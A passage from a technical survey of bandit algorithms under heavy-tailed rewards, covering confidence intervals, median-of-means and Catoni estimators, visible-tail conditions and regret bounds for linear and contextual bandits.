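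The theorem does not apply to a learner who knows a bound σ² on the variance, because the mixture G may then fall outside the class. A hidden reward of probability p that raises the mean by η adds about η²/p to the variance, so p must be at least about η²/σ² to keep the variance within the bound. A reward that common would probably appear within a few times σ²/η² draws. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) makes the point with Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a finite interval at every sample size once the variance bound is known.

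### Effective sample size

The theorem covers the worst distribution in the class, and many distributions are much easier. In October 2026, Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, published a measure of how hard a given distribution is. Let ξ = (X − μ)/σ be the reward's distance from its mean in standard deviations. Their parameter α is the largest γ for which

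E[ξ² · 1{ξ² ≤ γn/log(1/δ)}] ≥ γ.

The left side is the share of the variance that comes from deviations below a cut-off that grows with n. The parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and nα is the effective sample size, roughly the number of rewards that help estimate the variance.

For Gaussian rewards, α is close to 1. For the reward that is 1,000 with probability one in a million and otherwise 0, only the zeros fall below the cut-off when n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, so α is about 10⁻⁶ and the effective sample size is about 0.001. α rises to nearly 1 once n reaches about 3 million, when the sample contains about three large rewards on average. For any fixed distribution with finite variance, α tends to 1 as n grows, so the result is consistent with the central limit theorem.

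To build an interval, the learner has to supply a lower limit α₀ on α. It computes a median of means μ̂, splits the rewards into blocks, averages the squared distances from μ̂ within each block, and takes the median of those averages as σ̂². If most blocks contain no rare values, σ̂² can be too small, but with high probability it is at least α₀σ²/4. Dividing by √α₀ makes up for this, and the radius is

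Cσ̂√(log(1/δ)/(nα₀)).

The paper sets C = 5, but the error bounds it uses for μ̂ and σ̂ require C = 20. The larger constant doesn't change the order of the interval's length, σ√(log(1/δ)/(nα₀)), which is the best possible order. The guarantee requires nα₀ to be at least a constant times log(1/δ). When α is below log(1/δ)/n, the best intervals have length of order σ and don't shrink as n grows.

The learner cannot estimate α from the data. Hammouda and colleagues prove this with two distributions that differ only in a component of probability log(1/δ)/n. For n = 200 and δ = 0.05, this probability is 1.5 percent, or about three rewards in the sample. With α₀ = 0.1 in their construction, the other 98.5 percent of rewards in both distributions come from a Gaussian with mean 0.39 and variance 1. The rare rewards are about −25 in one distribution, which gives it a mean of 0, and exactly 0 in the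 other, which gives it a mean of 0.38.

With probability 0.049, the sample contains no rare rewards, in which case the two distributions produce identical data. An interval shorter than 0.38 misses at least one of the two means on every such sample, so its error probabilities under the two distributions add up to at least 0.049. To guard against the rare losses, a learner therefore needs an interval about this long even when none occur.

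Hammouda and colleagues stress that such rare values are part of the distribution and should not be removed as errors. Removing a catastrophic insurance claim, for example, changes the mean. In their simulations, they set α₀ = 0.25 throughout and drew data from mixtures with α of about 1, 0.25 and 0.1. As α fell, the t-interval and an interval that relies on approximate symmetry missed the mean at a rate above δ. The new interval's error rate stayed below δ in all three cases, but the interval was wider.

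### Assumptions that limit a hidden reward

If a set of reward values has total probability p, a sample of n rewards contains none of them with probability about exp(−pn). A confidence interval with error probability δ must therefore allow for unseen values with total probability up to about log(1/δ)/n. Each assumption in the table limits how much such values can add to the mean. The last column uses n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, which make log(1/δ)/n about 0.014.

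| Assumption | Largest hidden addition to the mean | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finite variance, no known bound | No limit | No limit |
| Variance at most σ² | σ√p | 0.118σ |
| Kurtosis at most κ | σκ^(1/4)p^(3/4) | 0.053σ for κ = 3 |
| Range of width c | cp | 0.014c |

With a known variance bound, substituting p = log(1/δ)/n gives σ√(log(1/δ)/n), the familiar sub-Gaussian radius without its constant.

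**A known range.** If all rewards lie in an interval of width c, the hidden addition is at most c log(1/δ)/n, so a radius based on the sample variance needs only an extra term of that order. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound supplies it. With V for the sample variance, the one-sided radius is

√(2V log(2/δ)/n) + 7c log(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The derivation combines two inequalities, each with error probability δ/2. Bernstein's inequality bounds the error of the sample mean in terms of the true σ, and a separate inequality for bounded rewards bounds σ by √V + c√(2 log(2/δ)/(n − 1)). Substituting this bound for σ adds 2c log(2/δ)/(n − 1) to the radius, and the range term in Bernstein's inequality adds c log(2/δ)/(3n). The coefficients 2 and 1/3 sum to 7/3.

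For the advert with a click rate of 1 percent and δ = 10⁻⁶, a typical empirical radius after 10,000 views is 0.009. Bernstein's inequality with the true variance gives 0.006, and Hoeffding's gives 0.026. Below about 260 views, the range term makes the empirical radius wider than Hoeffding's. In the example of the rare loss of 0.99999, the range term is 0.009 at n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, which covers the distance of 0.00001 between the sample mean and the true mean.

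Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári used a radius of this form in UCB-V, their 2009 version of UCB. Its regret is of order (σ_i²/Δ_i + c) log T for each suboptimal arm, even though the learner does not know σ_i². If one advert has a click rate of 1 percent and another 2 percent, σ²/Δ + c is about 2 for the worse advert. With Hoeffding's proxy of 1/4, the corresponding factor v/Δ is 25.

Researchers have since improved the interval. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) shows that an interval from Gaffke's test has the smallest possible limiting width for independent bounded rewards, both at ordinary confidence levels and when δ shrinks at either of two rates.

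Sometimes it is enough for rewards to be bounded on one side. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) tests hypotheses about the mean of non-negative data without assuming a finite variance. But non-negativity can give only a lower confidence bound, because a rare large reward can still raise the mean by any amount. UCB needs an upper confidence bound, so the useful assumption is that rewards never exceed a known value.

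**A known kurtosis bound.** The kurtosis is κ = E(X − μ)⁴/σ⁴. It is 3 for a Gaussian, 9 for an exponential, and about 98 for a click with probability 1 percent. It doesn't change if we shift the rewards or change their units, so a learner can know a bound on it without knowing anything about the size of σ.

If the kurtosis is at most κ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that rewards with total probability p contribute at most σ²√(κp) to the variance. With κ = 3 and p = 0.001, that is at most 5.5 percent of the variance. A sample much larger than κ log(1/δ) therefore reveals most of the variance. The reward that is 1,000 with probability one in a million has a kurtosis of about a million, so the bound κ = 3 excludes it.

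Lattimore (2017), in *A Scale Free Algorithm for Stochastic Bandits with Bounded Kurtosis*, turns this into a UCB algorithm. The squared error (X − μ)² has mean σ² and variance (κ − 1)σ⁴. Estimating σ² is thus another problem of estimating a mean under finite variance, and median of means solves it with a relative error of at most

ρ = √(192(κ − 1) log(C/δ)/n),

where C = e^(1/8). Once ρ is below 1, dividing the estimate by 1 − ρ gives an upper bound on σ².

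The learner doesn't know the μ in these squared errors, so it tries each candidate mean θ. For each θ, it computes the variance bound from (X − θ)² and checks whether θ exceeds the estimated mean by at most the resulting radius. The index is the largest θ that passes. With high probability, the true mean μ passes, so the index is at least μ.

The regret is asymptotically at most a constant times

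Σ_i Δ_i(κ − 1 + σ_i²/Δ_i²) log T.

The term σ_i²/Δ_i² reflects the samples usually needed to tell the arms apart, and κ − 1 reflects the additional samples needed to learn the variance. The constants are large; with κ = 3 and two arms, every index stays infinite for about the first 17,000 rounds, so the algorithm only alternates between the arms.

A moment restriction can also give a finite-sample interval that becomes exact as n grows. *Can we have it all?* (2025) constructs such intervals for means and linear regressions, including for unbounded data.

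If rewards are symmetric around their mean μ, any rare gain is matched by an equally likely loss of the same size, and the two cancel in the mean. The learner can then build a confidence interval for μ without estimating the variance. For example, it can split 1,000 rewards into 100 blocks of ten. Each block average is below μ with probability at most 1/2, and the same bound holds for being above μ. So μ lies between the 26th lowest and the 26th highest block averages, except with probability at most 6 × 10⁻⁷. For Gaussian rewards with σ = 1, this interval has a radius of about 0.21, compared with 0.17 when the learner knows σ.

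Devroye and colleagues assume only approximate symmetry. Their construction requires an average of at least n/log(1/δ) rewards to fall on each side of the mean with probability at least 1/3. This holds for averages of enough rewards if a moment of order above 2 is bounded relative to σ. Hammouda and colleagues show that the condition can fail when α is small, which is why the symmetry-based interval failed in their simulations.

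### Giving up logarithmic regret

Without any of these assumptions, logarithmic regret is impossible. Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Bandit algorithms: Letting go of logarithmic regret for statistical robustness* for consistent algorithms, meaning those whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every bandit in a class. If the class contains all bounded distributions, all sub-Gaussian distributions, or all distributions with some finite moment of order above 1, then a consistent algorithm's regret divided by log T goes to infinity on every bandit with a suboptimal arm.

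The proof uses the Lai–Robbins lower bound. KL_inf is zero for these classes because adding a reward that occurs with probability p changes a distribution by a KL divergence of only about p, no matter how much it raises the mean. A UCB algorithm tuned for variance proxy 1 has logarithmic regret on the bandits it was designed for, but its regret grows as a power of T on some bandits with a larger proxy.

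The remedy is to widen the intervals slowly over time. For light-tailed rewards, Ashutosh and colleagues use the radius √(f(t) log t/n), where f grows without limit but more slowly than any power of t. Eventually f(t) exceeds the constant needed for the true variance proxy, and from then on the regret per arm is at most of order f(T) log T/Δ. They give similar algorithms for heavy-tailed rewards, based on truncated means and median of means.

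The wait can be very long because the standard analysis requires f(t) to exceed about twice the proxy. With f(t) = log log t, this takes about 1,600 rounds for a proxy of 1 and about 5 × 10²³ rounds for a proxy of 2. The paper therefore suggests adding a constant to f based on a rough guess of the proxy. The constant shortens the wait if the guess is good, and the algorithm remains consistent if the guess is wrong.

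### The price of an unknown moment bound

Regret that is nearly logarithmic on each fixed bandit can still be very large in the worst case. *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues, 2023) proves that an algorithm that does not know the bound u on E X² cannot keep its regret within a fixed multiple of √(uT) for every u. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti and Metelli, July 2026) works out what regret such an algorithm can achieve.

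In the finite-variance case, suppose that, for every u, an algorithm's regret is at most √u · A(T) on every bandit whose second moments are at most u. Suppose also that its regret on any fixed bandit is eventually at most B(T) times the sum of the gaps. Then, for a fixed number of arms, B(T) · A(T)² is at least of order T².

A rough version of the argument uses an ordinary bandit with two arms, where the learner pulls the worse arm about B times. Now suppose that arm also has a rare reward that appears with probability 1/B on each pull and is large enough to make the arm better by a margin D. With probability about 1/e, the rare reward does not appear in B pulls. The learner then behaves as before and loses D in almost every round, so its regret is of order TD. The rare reward has size about DB, so it adds about D²B to the second moment, and √u is about D√B. The worst-case guarantee requires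 TD to be at most of order D√B · A, which gives A²B ≥ T² up to a constant.

Several earlier results lie on or near this frontier:

- If A is of order √T, the rate with a known bound, then B has to be of order T. The guarantee on fixed bandits is then no better than choosing at random.
- The exploration schedule of Vakili and colleagues has regret of order √T on each fixed bandit. Its worst-case rate can therefore be no better than T^(3/4).
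- If B is nearly logarithmic, as for the slowly widening intervals, A is nearly linear.
- The two guarantees balance when both are of order T^(2/3).

For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. Bounded rewards with an unknown range are easier, and the balanced rate is √T. In the argument above, the range would be about DB instead of D√B, which gives AB ≥ T.

Genalti and Metelli match the frontier, up to logarithmic factors, with an explore-then-commit algorithm called AdaR-ETC. In its balanced version for finite variance, it works as follows:

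1. Pull the K arms in rotation for about K^(1/3)T^(2/3) rounds, plus K pulls for each block that median of means will use.
2. Compute each arm's median of means with 8 log(KT³) blocks, rounded up.
3. Play the arm with the highest estimate until the horizon.

No step requires a confidence radius, so the algorithm avoids the Bahadur–Savage problem. With a fixed number of arms, each estimate has an error of order √u · T^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors. Committing to the wrong arm adds at most about this much regret per round, or √u · T^(2/3) in total, and the exploration also takes order T^(2/3) rounds.

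The algorithm explores more than necessary on easy bandits. With two arms and a million rounds, it pulls each arm 6,638 times before committing. If the gap between the arms' means equals one standard deviation, robust UCB with Catoni's estimator and a known variance pulls the worse arm at most about 280 times.

The estimates don't depend on which moments are finite, so the same schedule works when the variance is infinite. The table gives the exponent of T in the worst-case regret, ignoring logarithms.

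| Order of the finite moment | Learner knows the order and the bound | Learner knows only the order | Learner knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The exponents in the last column are the best possible for an algorithm that keeps the T^(2/3) rate under finite variance. A different schedule can achieve a lower exponent at another order, but it loses that rate. No algorithm has sublinear worst-case regret over all orders above 1 at once, because the exponent approaches 1 as the order approaches 1.

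### Which best arms allow the known-variance rate

Some additional assumptions avoid this extra regret. Genalti and colleagues assume truncated non-positivity, which requires the best arm to satisfy E[X · 1{|X| > M}] ≤ 0 for every M ≥ 0. Setting rewards with |X| > M to zero then cannot lower the best arm's mean, so the learner can apply the empirical Bernstein bound to the truncated rewards and still have a valid upper confidence bound for that arm. The learner chooses M from a separate half of the data by solving an equation like the one in Lee and Valiant's estimator. The resulting algorithm, AdaR-UCB, nearly matches the regret of robust UCB without needing any moment as input.

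The assumption suits losses better than gains. At M = 0 it requires the best arm's mean to be zero or negative, so it excludes Pareto rewards, and adding a constant to every reward can break it. Symmetry also suffices, and neither assumption implies the other. In 2025, Genalti and Metelli asked whether some assumption covers every case in which the learner can do without the moment bound and incur no extra regret.

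In November 2026, Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, answered with a condition on the best arm alone. Let E be a set of possible rewards with probability 1 − p, and treat the rewards outside E as hidden. Define

b_E = E[(X − μ) · 1{X ∉ E}] and v_E = (1 − p) · Var(X | X ∈ E).

Here b_E is how much the hidden rewards add to the mean, and v_E measures the spread of the visible ones. The best arm has visible tails if, for some constants a and q,

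b_E ≤ a√(p · v_E) for every E with 0 < p ≤ q.

After about 1/p pulls, the sample has a good chance of containing no hidden rewards, and the average of the visible ones has a standard error of about √(p · v_E). The condition therefore limits the part of the mean still missing to a constant number of standard errors, which a radius computed from the visible spread can cover. The condition restricts only hidden gains, because a hidden loss makes the best arm look better than it is, and an optimistic algorithm can still work with that error.

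Every symmetric distribution with a finite mean satisfies the condition with a = √(3/2) and q = 1/4, and some shifted Pareto distributions satisfy it with larger a and smaller q. The reward that is 1,000 with probability one in a million fails the condition for every a if q is at least 10⁻⁶, because excluding the large reward leaves only zeros, so v_E is zero while b_E is about 0.001. A second version of the condition, for moments measured from zero, covers rewards that satisfy truncated non-positivity, symmetric rewards, and Pareto rewards whose tail index is bounded away from 1.

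Do and Nguyen's algorithm, VT-UCB, takes a, q and the horizon as inputs. It computes each arm's index in four steps:

1. Take the median of about 32 log T initial rewards as a rough centre, and don't use those rewards again.
2. From the n later rewards, discard the ℓ that lie farthest from the centre, where ℓ is 24 log T rounded up.
3. Average the remaining rewards, and record their mean squared distance V from the centre and their largest distance M from it.
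4. Add 3(1 + a)w to the average, where w = √(2Vℓ/n) + 9ℓM/n.

In the last step, 3w covers the sampling error and 3aw covers the part of the mean that trimming may have removed. The centre doesn't have to be accurate for the best arm, because a poor centre only increases V and keeps the index optimistic.

If the best arm has visible tails, a competing arm with standard deviation σ and gap Δ receives at most

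log T · [C₀ + (C₁σ/Δ)²]

pulls, where C₀ is of order 1/q and C₁ is of order 1 + a. This is the rate of robust UCB with a known variance, up to constants. The constants are very large. Even with a = 0 and a gap of one standard deviation, the guarantee is vacuous until about 300 million rounds.

The condition is also necessary for this rate. Suppose an algorithm stays within the pull limit above whenever the best arm's reward is constant. Take a distribution ν that violates the condition for some E, with p at most 1/(8C₀) and b_E greater than 4C₁√(p · v_E). Let π be ν conditioned on the hidden rewards not occurring. Compare two bandits, each with one arm whose reward is a constant halfway between the means of π and ν.

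If the other arm has distribution π, the constant arm is best. The spread of π is small compared with the gap, so the pull limit allows fewer than about 0.4 log T/p pulls of π. If the other arm has distribution ν instead, that arm is best, but the algorithm receives the same data and pulls it just as rarely until a hidden reward appears. The probability that none appears in so few pulls falls only like T^(−η) for some η < 1, and when none appears, the algorithm loses the gap in most rounds. Its regret is therefore at least of order T^(1−η).

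For the reward of 1,000 with probability one in a million, the constant arm gives 0.0005. VT-UCB at q = 1/4 has C₀ = 240, which makes the exponent 1 − η equal to 0.9995, so the regret is nearly linear.

The learner still has to know a and q. Do and Nguyen prove that no algorithm has logarithmic regret on every bandit whose best arm has visible tails for some unknown a and q. Restarting VT-UCB with slowly increasing a and slowly decreasing q works on all these bandits, but the regret then exceeds log T by a factor that grows without limit, as slowly as the user likes.

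## Linear and contextual bandits

The algorithms so far keep a separate estimate for each arm, so a learner with a thousand adverts must estimate a thousand means. In a linear bandit, each arm is a vector a of d known features, and its mean reward is the inner product ⟨a, θ⟩ = a₁θ₁ + … + a_dθ_d, where θ is an unknown vector common to all arms. If ten features describe every advert, the learner needs to estimate only ten numbers, and the reward from showing one advert also helps estimate the means of the others.

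In a contextual bandit, the features describe both the advert and the current round, such as who is visiting the page, so the available vectors change from round to round.

### From an average to a least-squares fit

In round t, the learner chooses a vector a_t and receives the reward X_t = ⟨a_t, θ⟩ + e_t, where e_t is noise. It may never see the same vector twice, so it cannot simply average. Instead, it takes as its estimate θ̂_t the vector θ′ that minimises

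Σ_s (X_s − ⟨a_s, θ′⟩)² + ρ‖θ′‖²,

where the sum runs over the rounds so far and ρ is a positive constant that makes the solution unique. The solution is

θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ_s X_s a_s, with V_t = ρI + Σ_s a_s a_sᵀ.

The d × d matrix V_t generalizes the pull count. For a unit vector u, uᵀV_t u = ρ + Σ_s ⟨u, a_s⟩² measures how much data the learner has in direction u. An ordinary bandit is the case where a_t has a 1 in the position of the chosen arm and 0 elsewhere. V_t is then diagonal with entries N_i(t) + ρ. The estimate for arm i is its total reward divided by N_i(t) + ρ, which is the sample mean shrunk slightly towards zero.

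As with separate arms, the tail assumption is conditional:

E[exp(λe_t) | past, a_t] ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every real λ.

*Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) uses this form, in which the noise must have mean zero given the past and whichever arm the learner chooses. Suppose a doctor gives higher doses to patients who look sicker, and the features do not record how sick they look. The noise can then have mean zero given the past alone but not given the dose, and more data of the same kind will not correct the fit.

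### The self-normalised bound

The noise affects the estimate through the vector S_t = Σ_s e_s a_s. In an ordinary bandit, its i-th entry is arm i's total error. A bound on S_t has to hold in every direction, although the learner has more data in some directions than in others. The solution of Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, is to measure S_t in units set by V_t, which is why the bound is called self-normalised. The proof extends the one-dimensional method of mixtures:

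1. Fix a vector u and let M_t(u) = exp(⟨u, S_t⟩ − (v/2) Σ_s ⟨u, a_s⟩²). Round t multiplies this by exp(λe_t − λ²v/2) with λ = ⟨u, a_t⟩. Once the learner has chosen a_t, λ is a fixed number, so the factor has expectation at most 1. M_t(u) is therefore a non-negative supermartingale.
2. Average M_t(u) over a Gaussian u with mean zero and covariance I/(vρ). As in one dimension, the average has a closed form: √(ρ^d/det V_t) · exp(S_tᵀV_t⁻¹S_t/(2v)).
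3. By Ville's inequality, this average stays below 1/δ in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ.

Write ‖z‖_A for √(zᵀAz). Taking logarithms gives

‖S_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ v[log(det V_t/ρ^d) + 2 log(1/δ)] for every t.

(The version for all t in the preprint has lost the minus sign from one exponent, which turns the ratio of determinants into a product.)

The determinant term appears because the bound covers all directions at once. Round t multiplies the determinant by 1 + ‖a_t‖²_{V_{t−1}⁻¹}, so choosing an arm in a well-explored direction barely changes it. If no feature vector is longer than 1, the term is at most d log(1 + t/(ρd)). For d = 10, ρ = 1 and 10,000 rounds, this maximum is 69, and 2 log(1/δ) is 28 at δ = 10⁻⁶. With v = 1, the bound on ‖S_t‖_{V_t⁻¹} is then 9.8. Dani, Hayes and Kakade's earlier bound, from 2008, gives about 617.

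The bound on S_t gives a confidence set for θ. Since θ̂_t − θ = V_t⁻¹(S_t − ρθ), a learner who knows that ‖θ‖ ≤ B has

‖θ̂_t − θ‖_{V_t} ≤ β_t, where β_t = √(v[log(det V_t/ρ^d) + 2 log(1/δ)]) + √ρ·B.

The vectors that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂_t, which is narrower in directions with more data. Suppose there are two features, ρ = 1, and the learner has chosen (1, 0) 99 times and (0, 1) three times. The ellipsoid then extends β_t/10 from its centre along the first axis and β_t/2 along the second. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean reward of any arm a differs from its estimate ⟨a, θ̂_t⟩ by at most β_t‖a‖_{V_t⁻¹}, which is the arm's radius.

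### A single constant feature

If d = 1 and the feature is always 1, there is one arm with mean θ. After n pulls with ρ = 1, V_n is n + 1 and S_n is the sum of the errors. The self-normalised bound becomes

S_n²/(n + 1) ≤ v log((n + 1)/δ²).

Taking the square root and dividing by n gives exactly the normal-mixture interval for a sample mean, whose radius is 0.114 at n = 1,000, v = 1 and δ = 0.05. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give a slightly wider interval, with radius 0.118, because they bound the logarithm of the determinant instead of computing it exactly.

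The one-dimensional ellipsoid is wider than this interval because it is centred on the shrunken estimate, so its radius includes the term √ρ·B to allow for the shrinkage. With B = 5, that term adds 0.158 to the radius, although shrinkage moves the estimate by only about 0.005.

Using one ellipsoid for K unrelated arms also makes each arm's interval wider than necessary, because the determinant term adds up over the arms. For ten arms with 1,000 pulls each and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise part of each arm's radius is 1.6 times as large as with separate intervals at δ/10.

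With separate intervals of this kind and v = 1, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that the regret of UCB stays below

Σ_i (3Δ_i + (16/Δ_i) log(2K/(Δ_iδ)))

at every horizon, with probability at least 1 − δ. For two arms with a gap of 0.2 and δ = 0.05, this is 480. The result is compatible with the Lai–Robbins lower bound, which concerns expected regret. In the remaining 5 percent of runs, regret can grow in proportion to T.

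### From the ellipsoid to √T regret

The linear version of UCB, called LinUCB or OFUL, chooses the arm with the largest ⟨a, θ̂⟩ + β‖a‖_{V⁻¹}, using θ̂, β and V from the previous round. As in the proof for UCB, if the ellipsoids all contain θ, the regret in round t is at most 2β_{t−1}w_t, twice the radius of the chosen arm, where w_t = ‖a_t‖_{V_{t−1}⁻¹}.

The UCB proof then counts the pulls of each arm. Here the arms share data, so the proof adds up the radii instead. Take ρ = 1 and feature vectors no longer than 1, so that w_t ≤ 1. Since x ≤ 2 log(1 + x) for x between 0 and 1, and each round multiplies the determinant by 1 + w_t²,

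Σ_t w_t² ≤ 2 log det V_T ≤ 2d log(1 + T/d).

By Cauchy–Schwarz, Σ_t w_t is at most √(T Σ_t w_t²). With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is therefore at most

2β_T √(2dT log(1 + T/d)).

Since β_T is of order √(vd log T), the regret is of order d√(vT), up to logarithmic factors. One factor of √d comes from the ellipsoid's radius and the other from the number of directions to explore. This rate does not depend on the number of arms, so there can be infinitely many. No algorithm can improve on d√T in general.

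With d = 10, v = B = 1 and δ = 1/T, the bound is about 393,000 for a million rounds, compared with a maximum possible regret of two million. For 10,000 rounds it is about 24,000, which is vacuous because regret cannot exceed 20,000.

Finding the arm with the largest index is NP-hard for some infinite sets of arms. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore let the learner repeat its last choice until det V_t has doubled. In the example, the learner then searches at most 166 times in a million rounds, but the main term of the regret bound grows by a factor of √2.

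Liu and colleagues describe which arms LinUCB chooses in the hardest case, when the gaps are of order 1/√T. The gaps are then so small compared with the radii that LinUCB almost always chooses an arm with nearly the largest radius. In the long run, its choices approach a D-optimal design, an allocation of pulls that maximises the determinant of the average of a_t a_tᵀ and that statisticians use to estimate θ efficiently. The regret grows like √T times the average of the rescaled gaps, where each gap is multiplied by √T and weighted by its arm's share of pulls in the design.

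### Noise with heavier tails

If the noise only has variance at most σ² given the past and the chosen arm, M_t(u) can have infinite expectation and the proof fails at its first step. A Chebyshev-type bound still holds. In round t, the conditional expectation of ‖S_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹} exceeds its previous value by at most σ²‖a_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹}, which is at most σ² log(det V_t/det V_{t−1}). Summing over rounds and applying Ville's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

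‖S_t‖_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ σ√(d log(1 + T/(ρd))/δ) for every t ≤ T.

For d = 10, 10,000 rounds and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is about 8,300σ, compared with 9.8 under the sub-Gaussian assumption with v = 1. Taking δ of order T^(−1/3) balances the regret from wide ellipsoids against the regret from failure, and gives expected regret of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on dimension.

Martinez-Taboada, Gonzalez and Ramdas (2026), in *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity*, first posted in November 2025, study noise between these two cases. They assume the Bernstein condition, which limits every moment:

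E[|e_t|^m | past, a_t] ≤ ½ m! b^(m−2) σ² for every m ≥ 2.

Centred exponential noise satisfies it, while Pareto noise does not. The proof replaces the mixture over directions with a supermartingale built from cosh(λ‖S_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}), using an inequality for the norms of random vectors that Pinelis proved in 1994. If the learner knows σ², b and T, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖S_t‖_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ σ√(2D log(2/δ)) + b log(2/δ) for every t ≤ T,

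where D is at most d log(1 + T/(ρd)). The leading regret term is dσ√T up to logarithms, so the variance replaces the proxy.

The new bound isn't always smaller than the sub-Gaussian bound, because it multiplies the dimension term by log(2/δ) instead of adding the two. Noise between −1 and 1 allows v = 1 and b = 1/3. With d = 10, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the new bound is smaller only if σ is below about 0.33. In simulations with a related bound, Martinez-Taboada and colleagues got wider intervals than the sub-Gaussian method for uniform noise and narrower ones for more concentrated noise. For bounded noise with a constant but unknown variance, they give a version that estimates the variance.

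### Huber regression

If rewards are only assumed to have finite variance, the learner needs a robust replacement for least squares. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits*, explain why two of the estimators used for separate arms work poorly in the linear setting. Median of means requires repeated rewards from the same feature vector, and a contextual bandit may never see the same vector twice. Truncating rewards requires a bound on their raw moments, so the confidence radius stays wide even if there is no noise.

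Huber regression limits how much an extreme reward can affect the fit. The Huber loss of a residual x is x²/2 when |x| ≤ τ and τ|x| − τ²/2 otherwise, so its slope never exceeds τ in absolute value. Li and Sun applied this to linear bandits with finite variance in 2023. They also divided each residual by a scale σ_s, at least as large as a known bound ν_s on that round's standard deviation, so that noisy rounds count less. The design matrix becomes V_t = ρI + Σ_s a_s a_sᵀ/σ_s², and the leading regret term is d√(Σ_t ν_t²). If ν_t is 1 in one round out of a hundred and 0.1 in the rest, this term is about a seventh of d√T.

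The Huber fit has no closed form, so the learner has to store all the data and solve the problem again in every round. Wang and colleagues replace this with a single step,

θ̂_{t+1} = θ̂_t − V_t⁻¹∇ℓ_t(θ̂_t),

where ℓ_t is the Huber loss of the latest reward. If the result has norm above B, the learner moves it to the nearest allowed point in the norm defined by V_t. The cost of a step depends on d but not on t.

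The threshold τ_t is of order √n in a direction with n earlier rewards, much like the cut-offs of the truncated mean. In poorly explored directions, the algorithm also raises the scale σ_t so that the error of the current estimate stays within the quadratic part of the loss.

The learner must know T, B and a bound on the variance, either σ_t² for each round t or a single σ² for all rounds. The leading regret term is d√(Σ_t σ_t²) with separate bounds and dσ√T with a single bound. If only a moment of order 1 + ε is finite, with a known bound, the regret is of order dT^(1/(1+ε)), and this power of T is the best possible. But the constants are very large. For ten features and a million rounds with σ = 1, the formula for the ellipsoid's radius gives about 14,800, while the sub-Gaussian β_T in the earlier example is 13.

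Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, extend the one-step method to rewards that an adversary may alter, for example through click fraud. If the alterations add up to at most C in absolute value and the learner knows C and the variance bound, the regret under finite variance is of order d√T + dC. They also prove sublinear regret when the learner knows neither.

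### Catoni's estimator for general reward functions

*Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards*, by Ye, Jin, Agarwal and Zhang, uses a different robust estimator and assumes that the mean reward is a function in a known class, which need not be linear. The noise in round t has variance at most σ_t² and absolute value at most R, where R can be very large.

To compare two candidate functions f and g, the learner looks at the difference between their squared errors on a reward X:

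(f − X)² − (g − X)² = (f − g)² + 2(f − g)(g − X).

Only the last term contains noise. The learner divides each term by a scale based on σ_t², then averages the noisy ones with Catoni's estimator. The learner then picks the function that does best in its worst comparison with any other function, and uses all functions close to it as a confidence set.

If the learner knows every σ_t², the leading regret term is √(Σ_t σ_t² · d_F log N), where d_F and log N measure the size of the function class. For linear functions both are of order d, so the term is again d√(Σ_t σ_t²). The bound depends on R only through logarithms, whereas many earlier variance-based bounds include a term proportional to R.

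This sum uses the variances of the arms the learner chooses. Ye and colleagues prove that the best arm's variance cannot replace them. If the best arm gives a constant reward and the other is noisy, the learner still has to sample the noisy arm to learn that it is worse.

If the variances are unknown, the learner groups rounds by how uncertain its predictions were and estimates only the total variance in each group. This method requires a fourth-moment condition, Var(e_t² | past) ≤ c · Var(e_t | past), and multiplies the leading term by √d in the linear case.

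The table compares the methods for linear rewards, ignoring logarithms.

| Method | Noise, given the past and the chosen arm | Known tail parameters | Leading regret term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues) | Sub-Gaussian | v | d√(vT) |
| Least squares (Martinez-Taboada and colleagues) | Bernstein condition on all moments | σ² and b | dσ√T |
| One-step Huber (Wang and colleagues) | Finite variance | σ_t² in each round, or one bound | d√(Σσ_t²) |
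| Catoni (Ye and colleagues) | Finite variance, noise within ±R | σ_t² in each round, and R | d√(Σσ_t²) |
| Catoni, unknown variance (Ye and colleagues) | Fourth-moment condition, noise within ±R | R | d^(3/2)√(Σσ_t²) |

The fourth-moment condition always holds with c = R², because e_t⁴ is at most R²e_t². But the regret bound also has a term proportional to √c, so with c = R² the bound again grows in proportion to the range. This happens with the reward of 1,000 with probability one in a million, whose smallest valid c is about R². The method improves on earlier bounds when c is much smaller than R², but it is hard to implement because the learner has to search over pairs of functions and use a different Catoni scale for each pair.

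## Reinforcement learning: values, transitions and rewards

In a Markov decision process, an action affects the next state as well as the reward, so the learner also has to estimate that state's value.

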